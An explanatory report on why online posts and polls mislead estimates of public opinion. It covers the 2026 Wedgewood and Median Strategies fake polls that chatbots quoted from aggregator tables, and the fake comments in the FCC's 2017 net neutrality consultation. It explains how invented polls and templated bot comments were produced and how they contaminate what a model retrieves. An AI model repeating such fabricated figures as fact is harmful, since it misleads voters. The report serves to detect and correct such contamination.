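# How language models should estimate public opinion from contaminated online text

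## What public opinion is and why online posts do not measure it

Public opinion, as pollsters use the term, is the way a population divides over a question. People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what the public thinks. A model can answer from what it retains from training, from web pages it looks up, or from published polls. Any of these sources may contain *contamination*, which means posts, answers or polls that do not come from the real people they appear to come from. Judging the harm contamination does requires knowing what a clean source would show, and web text is a poor guide to public opinion even when real people wrote all of it.

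A model asked about public opinion should estimate the distribution of answers to a stated question, in a stated population, at a stated time. "Most people want a carbon tax" leaves out all three. A usable version, with invented figures, is "In July, 46% of US adults favoured a tax of $40 a ton on carbon emissions, 41% opposed it and 13% had no view." The *target population* is the group whose views the question asks about, here US adults. If it were registered voters instead, or the people who will vote in November, the right answer would change even though nobody had changed their mind.

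*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that "public opinion" covers both the beliefs that members of a political community hold and the responses that imperfect instruments draw out of them. The definition above uses the second sense, mainly because an estimate of those responses can be right or wrong.

### How a survey estimates it

In a *probability sample*, every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, keeps a standing panel of randomly selected adults. For one survey in July 2026, it sampled 4,173 of them, and 3,554 responded. An *opt-in survey* takes people who signed up or clicked through, so their chance of selection is unknown. Newspaper reader polls are the crudest kind, and commercial panels of paid volunteers are more careful. Opt-in polling is cheap and has spread over the past decade.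 Dimock (2026) wrote in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that some opt-in firms have decent records, but their methods are often so opaque that outsiders cannot tell good modelling from educated guessing.

The *margin of error* covers only the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of n people who split near 50–50, it is about 0.98/√n at the usual 95% confidence level, or 1.6 points for 3,554 people. Pew published 1.9. A gap like that is normal when researchers weight the answers, because unequal weights make a sample only as precise as a smaller one (here, one of about 2,700). The margin applies to a single share. The margin on one side's lead over the other is roughly twice as large, because each person who switches sides changes the lead by two.

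Polls can also be distorted by *nonresponse*. Pew's 85% response rate in July covers only the panel members invited to that survey. The cumulative rate, which also accounts for people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3%. Nonresponse is harmless if the people who decline think like the people who answer, but it can distort the result a lot if they don't. If the public is evenly split, and 4% of supporters answer the survey but only 3% of opponents do, supporters will make up 57% of the sample. A bigger sample from the same method will give 57% again.

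*Weighting* is the standard correction for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose graduates are a third of the population but half of the sample, and 60% of graduates favour a measure against 40% of everyone else. The raw result is 50%. If pollsters count each graduate for less and each non-graduate for more, so that both groups have their true shares, the result falls to 47%. Statisticians call this post-stratification. Election pollsters became much more likely to weight by education after 2016, according to *Polling Accuracy*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the field's professional society.

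Weighting only works on traits that people report correctly. Many firms also weight by how respondents say they voted last time. Nuttycombe and Foley concluded in *Total Recall Bias* that a disproportionate number of Donald Trump's 2024 voters no longer say they supported him. If a pollster scales up those who still say so to match the actual 2024 result, the weighted sample has too many Trump voters. The estimated effect on a national poll is one to two points.

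Question wording is part of what a survey measures. "Do you favour a carbon tax?" and "Do you favour a carbon tax if the money goes back to households?" have different distributions of answers, and neither distribution is the true one. Question order can also matter. Pew Research Center has cautioned that asking about the presidential vote first may influence what people then say about the House of Representatives.

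### Why posts mislead when every author is real

A large collection of posts differs from a large survey because people decide for themselves whether to post and how often. The tally of posts depends on those decisions as much as on people's opinions.

Suppose everyone takes a side on some measure. Let s be the share of the public in favour. Over some period supporters write a posts each on average, and opponents write b, with silent people counting as zero. For every 100 people, supporters produce 100 × s × a posts and opponents produce 100 × (1 − s) × b. So the supportive share of all posts is

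s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

If 40% of people support the measure, 60% oppose it, and supporters post three times as often as opponents (a = 3, b = 1), then the share of posts backing the measure is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

The relation is simpler in odds. The odds of support among posts equal the odds among people multiplied by a/b; here, 2:3 times 3 gives 2:1. Dividing by a/b converts the odds among posts back to the odds among people, but the posts do not show what a/b is. A reader who sees 67% supportive posts, and knows only that neither side posts more than three times as often as the other, can conclude that support is between 40% and 86%. Reading a million posts instead of a thousand does not narrow that range. Statisticians have a general formula for this problem.

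Counting authors instead of posts corrects only part of the error. Suppose 40% of people support a policy and 60% oppose it. If 10% of supporters post 12 times each and 5% of opponents post 8 times each, the average supporter writes three times as many posts as the average opponent. Counting each author once removes the difference in posts per author, but supporters are still twice as likely to post, so they make up 57% of authors despite being a minority of the population.

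Real posting rates are far more unequal than this. In data for the year to June 2019, Pew Research Center (2019) found that 6% of US adults with public Twitter accounts wrote 73% of American adults' tweets about national politics. The median user in the study never tweeted about national politics, and 69% did so once or not at all. Only 22% of US adults used Twitter, so the prolific 6% were at most 1.3% of adults. Another Pew study, reported in The Hill's *25 percent of adult Twitter users responsible for 97 percent of posts*, found that a quarter of US adult users wrote 97% of the posts across all subjects.

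Those figures are old, and Twitter has since become X, but the same pattern formed in a newer experiment on Reddit. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans into six private groups in the summer of 2024 to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 of them commented at all. They wrote 5,819 comments, about 18 each, though one person wrote 114. Offering participants in two of the groups $2 for each day they commented narrowed the gap between the silent and the talkative but did not close it. Just over a third of participants stayed silent, which is probably a low figure because everyone had signed up for a study about discussion.

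Concentrated posting is a problem because there is decent evidence that heavy posters hold a different mix of views from everyone else, though the direction of the difference is hard to predict. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Bernstein, 2025) surveyed members of online communities and found that 72.1% of those who believed they were in the minority stayed silent, and that this group was half as likely to post as people who thought the majority agreed with them. On r/politics, a Reddit forum for US politics, the share of links that leaned liberal was 1.3 times the share of active members who were liberal. That fits the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet about views they believe are unpopular, which makes those views look even rarer.

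By contrast, Oswald and colleagues found that, among participants who posted at all, those who saw a wider gap between their own position and the group's wrote more. Both results can be true, since the earlier one concerns whether people speak and this one concerns how much they write once they have started. Participants who found the discussions toxic were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, the same perception was associated with more comments. These findings don't provide a standard ratio for correcting a tally of posts.

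*What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) summarises related work that compares outspoken users to the tip of an iceberg. The worry is that these users give citizens and researchers a misleading picture of everyone else, which then reaches people who never open the site, including legislators. A language model that reads the posts has the same problem. One proposed remedy is to show how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, which would at least show that silent readers exist, though not what they think.

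### The objection that polls create what they report

Surveys also have critics. In December 1947, the sociologist Herbert Blumer told a meeting of his colleagues that pollsters might not be studying public opinion at all. In his paper, published in 1948 and reprinted in his *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), he argued that opinion forms through the interaction of groups such as unions, companies and farmers' organisations, which have very unequal power. Opinion has an effect only through the views that reach the people who must act, and they weigh each view by its backing. A random sample discards this structure, so the pollster cannot tell whether a respondent "has the position of an archbishop or an itinerant laborer". Blumer also rejected the reply that public opinion is simply whatever polls measure, because it leaves open what the results mean.

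Blumer was right that a poll is a poor guide to some questions, such as how much pressure Congress will feel over a farm bill. What share of adults favour the bill is a different question, in which the archbishop and the labourer count equally by definition. Online posts are not a good measure of opinion in Blumer's sense either. Posting takes some effort, but a post rarely shows whom its author speaks for. The letters and petitions that Blumer listed as channels of influence are also easy to fake, as the US government's 2017 consultation on net neutrality showed.

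In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) questioned whether many people have opinions to collect. In a panel study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, answers to the same policy questions correlated weakly from one interview to the next. Converse also found that only a small part of the public tied its positions together in an ideological way. He argued that a large share of answers were little better than guesses, which he called *non-attitudes*. Suppose 40% of a poll's respondents have a real view and 70% of them are in favour, while the other 60% answer by tossing a coin. The poll will show 58% in favour, with more than half of that support coming from coin tosses.

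Researchers dispute how common non-attitudes are. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examined the same panel and rejected the thesis that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans have true attitudes, arguing that people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude. Some survey researchers still accept a milder version of the thesis. *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences* (2011) largely agrees that policy polls often manufacture "a fictitiously interested and attentive public" by pushing people to answer and ignoring how strongly they feel. Pollsters can reduce the problem by offering "no opinion" as an answer and asking how strongly people feel, but many published figures come without either.

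In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973) attacked three assumptions behind every poll: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. Against the third, he noted that French polling institutes had asked more than 200 questions about education since the unrest of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. The number rose because education had become a political problem and pollsters ask what their clients want to know.

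Bourdieu also examined how polls treat people who do not answer. Suppose 20% of respondents approve of the government, 50% disapprove and 30% give no reply. A newspaper that leaves out the last group can report 29% approval and 71% disapproval. These people are not a random selection, since he found that women failed to reply more often than men and that the gap grew as questions became more political.

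Yet Bourdieu thought that polls could contribute usefully to social science if researchers treated them rigorously, and he considered the usual complaints about unrepresentative samples hardly valid. The best reply to all three critics is that people who run a survey at least fix whom they ask and what they ask. Critics can look up the wording and the number of non-replies, as Bourdieu did to make his case. Nobody selects the people who post online, and each of them answers a question of their own choosing. Every objection to polls also applies to posts, which provide less information for tracing the resulting errors.

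### How accurate good polls are now

Elections are the main opportunity to check polls against a known result. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) examined 611 US polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. On average, they missed the margin between the two parties by 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. Errors on the margin sound worse than they are because, as Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* explained, 3 points on the margin is about 1.5 points on one candidate's share.

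Polls did less well in the midterm elections of November 2026. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, compared polling averages with results in 27 races for senator and governor and in the national House vote. The polls had the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. In the first version of the analysis, according to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), Democrats beat their polling averages by about 4 points on average, and by at least 2 points in 23 of the 27 races. With more votes counted, Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, put the average miss at 3.5 points, compared with a typical 2.8 since 1998.

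*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared final polls in six close Senate races and found that pollsters' average errors on the margin ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson, though Emerson's figure covers only four of the six races.

The cause of the 2026 polling miss matters more than its size for understanding public opinion. Morris argues that good pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. In his own poll, the adults who said they would definitely vote had favoured Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, and the people who turned out in 2026 had favoured her by about 5. He concedes that this comparison would miss some kinds of nonresponse, such as Trump voters who had switched sides and also avoided surveys. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than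 in 2016*, suggests that pollsters may have overcorrected for missing Republicans. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote, largely for that purpose. Both explanations could be true, and it is too early to say how much each contributed.

If turnout was the main source of the 2026 polling error, a poll of all adults on an issue avoids it. This fits Dimock's view that surveys are better at measuring attitudes than at predicting who will vote. But no official count will ever show how many adults favour a carbon tax, so errors from wording and nonresponse can go unnoticed. The election record suggests that a good poll is typically off by about two points on a share and occasionally by five. In Georgia's Senate race, for example, the polls were off by almost 10 points on the margin, which is about five on a share. The tally of posts in the example above was off by 27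 points on the share.

### Three routes to a model's answer

A language model that gives a figure for public opinion has reached it by one of three routes, or by some mixture of them.

A language model may estimate public opinion from memory. After training on a huge body of text, it can reproduce a good part of what that text reported about opinion, including old poll results and journalists' summaries of the public mood. It draws on the same memory when researchers tell it to answer a survey as a described person would. This memory stops at a cut-off date, and what the model learned from posts gives more weight to people who post more often. The memory is also contaminated by any training text whose apparent author does not exist. Machine-written political text is plentiful. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) counted 673,127 posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI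 agents, and classed 2.5% of them as political. Of those political posts, 42% also counted as propaganda. Readers of the forum know that AI agents write there, but a post may be copied elsewhere without that information.

The model may instead use *retrieval*, which means searching for documents and reading them before answering. For a question about opinion, the documents are often comments, posts and opinion articles. The whole posting-rate problem applies to them, and the search engine's ranking adds a further selection. Contamination here can include *synthetic personas*, which are invented people presented online as real, and *manufactured consensus*, in which a few coordinated actors make it appear that many independent people agree. Honest copying causes some of the same problems, because ten pages that repeat one press release also repeat its mistakes. The degree of such overlap among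 documents is their *source dependence*. Even a reader who knew exactly what fraction of the posts was fake could only put bounds on the real posters' views, and would still have to infer the public's views from theirs.

Retrieved polls are the best of the three, because the pollster has already fixed the question and the population. But opt-in surveys can include what Dimock calls "bogus respondents", some of them bot farms that use AI and others people who want the payment. They distort estimates especially for Hispanic and young adults. Someone can also announce a poll that never took place, and a *poll aggregator*, a site that collects polls from many firms into tables or averages, can list it next to real ones. The table gives a model a firm's name, a date and a percentage, and the model cannot tell from these alone whether the firm interviewed anyone.

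## The invented polls that chatbots repeated before the 2026 US midterms

From June to October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls published surveys of close races in the US midterm elections. It had invented almost all of the numbers. Several poll aggregators listed the surveys, and chatbots copied the numbers from the aggregators' tables when people asked who was ahead. The case is well documented because one aggregator obtained what Wedgewood presented as its raw data, and a research group was already recording chatbots' answers when the firm confessed.

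### From the first release to the admission

Wedgewood's first release, in June, was a poll of Louisiana's Senate primary. FiftyPlusOne, a poll aggregator, soon asked the new firm about its background and methods. Greenwood (2026) reported in *'It's Misinformation'* that Wedgewood replied by email, naming its leaders and describing its starting capital and plans. The New York Times, which keeps its own table of polls, asked who the pollsters were, who was paying, and how they drew their samples, reached respondents and weighted the answers. Wedgewood answered those questions too. FiftyPlusOne and the Times both listed its polls, as did the aggregators VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ. According to Roth Smith (2026), in *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media*, Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's newsletter, also included the results in its polling averages.

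In late June a fake Wedgewood poll put Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator running in a Democratic primary, in single digits. She later said her fundraising "dried up" after it came out and reporters began calling to ask whether she would leave the race. She withdrew before the primary. Nobody can tell how much of this the poll caused, but the donors and reporters who reacted to it had no way of knowing it was fake.

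On October 15 Wedgewood gave FiftyPlusOne raw data files, with one row for each supposed respondent. Such a file is much harder to invent than a pair of percentages, because the answers in each row have to fit together the way a real person's would. According to EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026), FiftyPlusOne reported that all 511 respondent IDs in a Mississippi file had nine digits. That proves little by itself, since survey software can issue IDs of equal length, but a published percentage doesn't allow even that check.

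FiftyPlusOne sent Wedgewood its questions on October 20, asked for answers by midnight, and planned to publish its investigation the next day. Wedgewood instead admitted on X that there was no real data behind "the vast majority" of its releases. It said it had wanted to find out how easily a made-up polling firm could gain acceptance, and concluded that it was "far too easy." It soon deleted the account.

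The statement blamed aggregators and the media for a lack of scrutiny. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) disputed this in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, saying they had vetted the firm. They had asked who ran it and received two names, confirmed that one of them had worked in polling before, and read the methodology statement closely. The firm's story did not seem odd, because pollsters sometimes leave a firm, start their own and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation. Burton also rejected the idea that the confession was the planned end of an experiment. In a post quoted in Raw Story's *Pollster scrambles amid looming investigation exposing their whole operation* (2026), he called it "an attempt to save face after they realized we caught them".

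The timing supports Burton's account, since the confession came within hours of the request for comment. FiftyPlusOne's account of the vetting is more compatible with Wedgewood's complaint than it seems. The aggregators did check whether the firm's people and the method they described were plausible, but neither check could show whether anyone had conducted an interview.

Wedgewood maintains that one poll, in Nebraska, was real. Supporters paid for it, including the head of data science at another aggregator, PollHub, who said he donated to help young pollsters. Estimates of opinion in Nebraska should still leave it out, because Wedgewood admits to inventing its other polls, which makes its claim about this one unreliable.

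### What the monitoring of chatbots found

Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, had commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to record how seven AI platforms answered voters' questions. The platforms were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and ordinary Google Search, with its AI-written overviews. Gardner (2026) explained in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers chose 63 races for the House, the Senate and governorships that two forecasting groups had rated in July as toss-ups or leaning one way. They copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Some were about who would win, and others were about candidates' policies, backgrounds and controversies, or how to vote.

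Between July 24 and October 20 this produced 151,872 answers. After the admission, the group searched them for mentions of Wedgewood. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of them quoted a Wedgewood poll as data. Those answers covered 15 of the 63 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of collection. Copilot produced 298 of them, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147, Perplexity 79, ordinary Google results 41, Google's AI Mode 33 and Gemini 13.

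Wedgewood's own website never appeared among the citations. The answers cited aggregators instead:

| Aggregator cited | Answers quoting Wedgewood | Share of the 869 |
|---|---|---|
| 270toWin | 481 | 55% |
| Pollsmax | 465 | 54% |
| RealClearPolling | 261 | 30% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 144 | 17% |
| PollingSource | 144 | 17% |
| Call The Map | 135 | 16% |
| PoliAgg | 127 | 15% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 97 | 11% |

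These counts add up to 1,854 because one answer can cite several sites. Another 72 answers cited none of the eight aggregators, so the remaining 797 cited an average of 2.3 each. If each linked table contains the same Wedgewood row, the tables are all copying one invented poll and are not independent sources, even though two or three links look like separate confirmations to a reader.

Of 122 answers on the Georgia races, 34 described the Wedgewood poll as the latest survey and 23 gave its sample size. None of the answers the group reviewed questioned the pollster. The sample size, which normally helps readers judge a poll, made an invented figure look more rigorous.

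### What the counts leave open

The platform counts don't show which chatbot was most prone to repeating fake polls, because the group did not report how many chances each one had to do so. A platform that rarely quotes polls will rarely quote a fake one. Copilot had the highest count, 298, and Gemini the lowest, 13. But if Copilot had quoted a poll in 6,000 answers about the affected races and Gemini in only 260 (both hypothetical figures), each would have an error rate of about 5%. A fair comparison needs, for each platform, the number of answers that quoted any poll in a race where a Wedgewood poll was available.

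The overall rate has the same problem. It was 0.6% (869 of 151,872 answers), but 48 of the 63 races had no Wedgewood answers. If the answers were spread evenly across races, about 36,000 of them concerned the other 15, and the rate there was 2.4%. Many of those 36,000 answers were about biographies or voting rules, so the risk was higher for someone who asked specifically about the polls in one of the 15 races. The published figures don't show how much higher.

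The group's second interim report gives error rates by platform for a different task, answering questions about how to vote. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. ChatGPT nevertheless produced more Wedgewood answers than Claude, so accuracy on one kind of election question may not carry over to another. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, disputed parts of the group's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

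The count of 869 is probably too low in one respect, because the search covered only answers that quoted a Wedgewood poll. An answer that gave only an aggregator's average could reflect Wedgewood's invented results without naming the firm, and the search would miss it.

Researchers asked all of these questions from a script, so the counts also do not measure how many voters saw a fake figure. The potential audience is large. About half of US adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

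All of these figures are interim, and the Wedgewood count stops on the day of the admission, so it cannot show how quickly chatbots stopped repeating the numbers afterwards. Innovating for the Public Good scheduled a final report for early November, with a full methodology and more than 300,000 answers. A breakdown of those answers by platform, question and date would resolve much of the uncertainty left by the October count.

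### How an invented number becomes a cited answer

The process starts when someone makes up and publishes two percentages, a sample size and a set of dates. This takes minutes and avoids the days of interviewing and considerable expense of a real state poll, so a fabricator can cover many races and release new numbers often.

An aggregator then decides whether to list the firm. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne both asked sensible questions at this stage, but they were about the firm and its stated methods. The published table doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checked a poll, and Wedgewood's row has the same columns as the row for a university that has polled the state for decades.

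Next, a voter asks a chatbot who is winning. The model searches and finds pages that include aggregators' tables, which suit the question well because they are current and full of figures. It may then quote the newest row. Preferring the newest poll favours whoever publishes most often, and outsiders have had the least time to examine that poll, although preferring the latest source is sensible for most facts.

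Finally, the model cites the table. The citation is accurate in the narrow sense that the page contains the number, so a careful voter who follows the link will come away more confident. To learn that something was wrong, the voter would have to look beyond the aggregator to the pollster, but none of the citations the group collected led to the pollster.

The error that one fake poll causes depends on how a model uses the table it appears in. Suppose four real polls give a candidate leads of 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, an average of 3.5, and a newer, invented poll gives a lead of 15. A model that quotes the latest poll is 11.5 points away from the real average. A model that averages all five polls reports 5.8, which is 2.3 points away, and one that reports the median gives 4, which is half a point away. Using the whole table therefore preserves most of the information in the real polls, but this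 protection disappears when a race has only one or two polls or when several of the polls are fake.

### Median Strategies, a cruder fake

Wedgewood was the second invented pollster of the year. The first, Median Strategies, withdrew its polls of the Los Angeles mayoral race and the contests for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada in August. Research Live's *Insights Association calls for vigilance after fake US polls* reported that Median Strategies told the Los Angeles Times on August 17 that its Los Angeles poll had been a "short-term social experiment". The operation was run by one person, Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate who identified himself in an interview with The Guardian, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. Berkemeyer's *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats* adds that he built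 the operation with AI.

*Mysterious Group Admits To Faking Polls* (Le Mahieu) reports that Median's Wisconsin poll gave Francesca Hong a double-digit lead in the Democratic primary for governor. She narrowly lost the August 11 primary to David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive (Curtis, 2026, *Polling Firm That Showed Francesca Hong Winning by Double Digits*). The withdrawal came six days after the vote.

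Median's Los Angeles poll showed Mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of Councilmember Nithya Raman, and Bass shared the result on X. Median claimed to have surveyed 560 voters, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. It had started posting on X only on August 9 and had 20 followers. *Group Published Bogus Polls on Los Angeles and WI Races*, a summary of the Los Angeles Times report reposted by yesthatjallen (2026), has further details.

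The fake poll's margin of error is correct for its sample size of 560 (0.98/√560 is 4.1%), but anyone who knows the formula or asks a chatbot for it can get this right. Many real pollsters publish margins that ignore weighting, so an exact match would be a bad way to catch fakes, even though it is slightly suspicious in a weighted poll.

Greenwood reported that the best-known aggregators largely excluded Median, whereas Wedgewood's effort showed knowledge of the industry. Median instead reached the public through news coverage and a candidate's post. A model that retrieves articles as well as tables could have picked it up from the coverage. Innovating for the Public Good's October search covered only Wedgewood, so it does not show whether any of the seven platforms picked up Median.

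### Which checks would have caught them

The pollster's record is the quickest thing to check. Neither firm had published a poll before the summer of 2026, and a model could have found this with one more search. Refusing to use new firms would have kept out both fakes, but it would also keep out every honest new pollster, and the PollHub donor had good reason to want more of those. This drawback is small for a chatbot, which doesn't have to judge whether a firm deserves a reputation. It can base its estimate on firms with a record where there are any, and say that a firm is new if it has to quote one.

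A record also becomes less useful over time. By October Wedgewood had been publishing releases for months. A fabricator who copies the average of other people's polls will do roughly as well as that average on election night, and so gain a respectable record without interviewing anyone.

Disclosed methods were a weak check on whether a poll was real. Wedgewood had a methodology statement and could explain its sampling and weighting to journalists at the New York Times. Pollsters' professional bodies have disclosure standards that help readers judge real polls, but fabricators can also use them as a guide to what to invent. Checking for disclosed methods would have worked better against Median, an anonymous site. Respondent-level data, a stronger form of disclosure, exposed Wedgewood, but it came four months after the first poll and took specialists to interpret. Clean data would not have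 settled the matter either, since real surveys can contain fake respondents.

Comparing a poll with others exposes a fake only when the fabricator is careless. Hong's double-digit lead might have looked suspicious beside other surveys. But Murphy (2026), in *Fake Polls, Real Polls Muddle Wisconsin Governor's Race*, judged that none of the polls in that primary, fake or real, were very accurate, so a model that trusted polls for agreeing with one another would have relied on a poor standard. Both firms also released polls of primaries, which often have few other polls for comparison.

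In a race with many polls, a fabricator can look up the average and publish something close to it, so too much agreement with the average is a warning sign. In an evenly split two-way race, chance alone gives the lead in a random sample of 500 people a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A poll of that size should land within one point of the true lead only about 18% of the time. If ten polls in a row from one firm sit within a point of the average, something other than random sampling is producing them. That could be fraud, but weighting by past vote also pulls honest polls together. The test needs a run of polls from the same firm, so it can't flag a firm's first few.

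Corrections only help people who ask a chatbot after they are made. Wedgewood's admission came two weeks before election day, early enough to matter for the general election but too late for McMorrow. Aggregators reacted quickly. Decision Desk HQ removed 17 polls and the New York Times removed 15, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Wedgewood Admitted Fabricating Its Polls* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 13 outlets' coverage. It also found that the outlets' lists of who had carried Wedgewood's numbers did not match, so there was no agreed list of pages to correct. The tables that mattered most for chatbots were those of 270toWin and Pollsmax, each of which appeared in more than half of the Wedgewood answers.

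Deleting a row is also a weak correction, because a model can still find the number in an old news story that doesn't mention the withdrawal. A notice that names the pollster and lists the withdrawn polls, such as the New York Times editor's note, helps only if the model searches for the pollster's name before quoting the figure. Copies of the old stories may also end up in the training text of later models, which could then repeat a Wedgewood number without looking anything up.

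## The fake comments on net neutrality in 2017

In the US government's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, fabricators filed millions of separate comments, each under the name of a supposed citizen, whereas Wedgewood invented totals for surveys that never took place. Investigators later counted the fake comments on both sides, so we can work out how much we could have learned about genuine opinion from the raw count.

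The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, telephone and internet services. When it wants to change a rule, it publishes a proposal and anyone may comment. Federal agencies must take these comments into account, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) notes, but they can still adopt a rule that most commenters oppose. Politicians and journalists often treat the number of comments on each side as a sign of what the public wants, which gives both sides a reason to inflate their numbers.

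In 2017, the FCC proposed repealing rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or from charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew a record 22 million comments, and the FCC went ahead with the repeal.

### Who produced the fakes

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the results of her office's investigation in May 2021. It found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gives the main groups:

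| Source | Comments | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For |
| One 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | Against |
| Unidentified source | 1.6 million | Against |
| Remaining comments | about 4.2 million | Unknown split |

The last row is a subtraction of rounded figures, so it is approximate.

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, to find people willing to sign a comment.

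One advertising company claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, the company had copied about 1.4 million of the names from stolen records dumped online in 2016. Most of the rest came from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. Most of these names belonged to real people, so checking that each commenter existed would not have caught the fakes. Investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but saw no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

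### What a contaminated count can show

Suppose 70 of 100 comments support a measure and 30 of the 100 are fabricated, but nobody knows which 30. If all the fakes are supportive, 40 of the 70 genuine comments (57%) support the measure. If all the fakes are opposed, all 70 genuine comments support it. Genuine support could be anywhere from 57% to 100%.

In general, if q is the supportive share of all comments and e is the fabricated share, genuine support lies between

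(q − e) / (1 − e) and q / (1 − e)

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). The bounds need no assumption about who made the fakes or why, and nobody can narrow them without more information.

If q is still 70% but only 5% of comments are fake, the range narrows to between 68% and 74%. The range widens as e grows, so someone who knows only that *at most* 30% of comments are fake can safely use the bounds for 30%. q must exceed (1 + e)/2 to guarantee that most genuine commenters support a measure. That threshold is 65% when 30% of comments are fake.

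The range covers genuine commenters, who are self-selected. If supporters might be up to three times as likely as opponents to comment, the lower limit for public support falls from 57% to 31%.

For the FCC comments, the contaminated share e is about 17.8 million out of 22 million, or 81%. If a side's raw share was between 19% and 81%, its support among genuine commenters could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. A side would have needed more than 90% of all comments for us to infer that most genuine commenters agreed with it.

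The raw share of comments opposing repeal could not have come close to that. There were 9.3 million fake comments against repeal, so 42% of all comments would have opposed it even if every genuine commenter had supported it. If every genuine commenter had opposed repeal, the share would have been 61%. In either case, the public would have looked fairly divided.

Investigators can get a more precise estimate than the bounds give if they know which side the fake comments were on. Suppose a tally had shown 12.8 million comments against repeal. Subtracting the 9.3 million fakes on that side leaves 3.5 million, or 83% of the 4.2 million genuine comments. But a small error in the tally would change this estimate a lot, because it depends on a small difference between large numbers. If the tally had been half a million too high, an error of about 2% of all the comments, the true figure would have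 been 71%.

Removing only one side's fakes can be worse than removing none, because it can create an artificial majority in a count that was merely uninformative. Suppose an analyst had removed all the industry's fakes but missed those opposing repeal. At least 69% of the remaining 13.5 million comments would have opposed repeal, even if every genuine commenter had favoured it.

### Removing duplicates and templates

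Before the attorney general reported, the data scientist Jeff Kao tried to filter form letters and the products of fraud campaigns out of all 22 million comments. Deleting identical texts would not have been enough, because more than a million comments for repeal came from bots that used language-generation software to vary the wording, according to *How Bots Broke the FCC's Public Comment System*, a magazine article reposted by HITB. Varying the wording does not take advanced AI, since a letter with ten phrases, each with four interchangeable versions, can appear in just over a million forms.

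Kao grouped comments by meaning, which can expose a template even when no two copies match. This left about 800,000 comments that he called "semantic standouts". Ryan Singel, a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, built on that work in a 2018 study, *Filtering Out the Bots*, which sorted the unique comments by state and congressional district (Stanford CIS, *#NetNeutrality*). The study's best-known result, that 99.7% of the unique comments opposed repeal, comes from a manual review of 1,000 comments, of which all but three opposed it (Education Week, 2018).

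If those 1,000 comments were a random sample, the share opposed among all 800,000 was very probably between 99.1% and 99.9%, so sampling error is a minor problem. The genuine comments that the filter removed create more uncertainty. If the attorney general's later count is right and all 800,000 unique comments were genuine, they made up only about a fifth of the 4.2 million genuine comments. Opposition among all genuine commenters could then have been anywhere from 19% to almost 100%.

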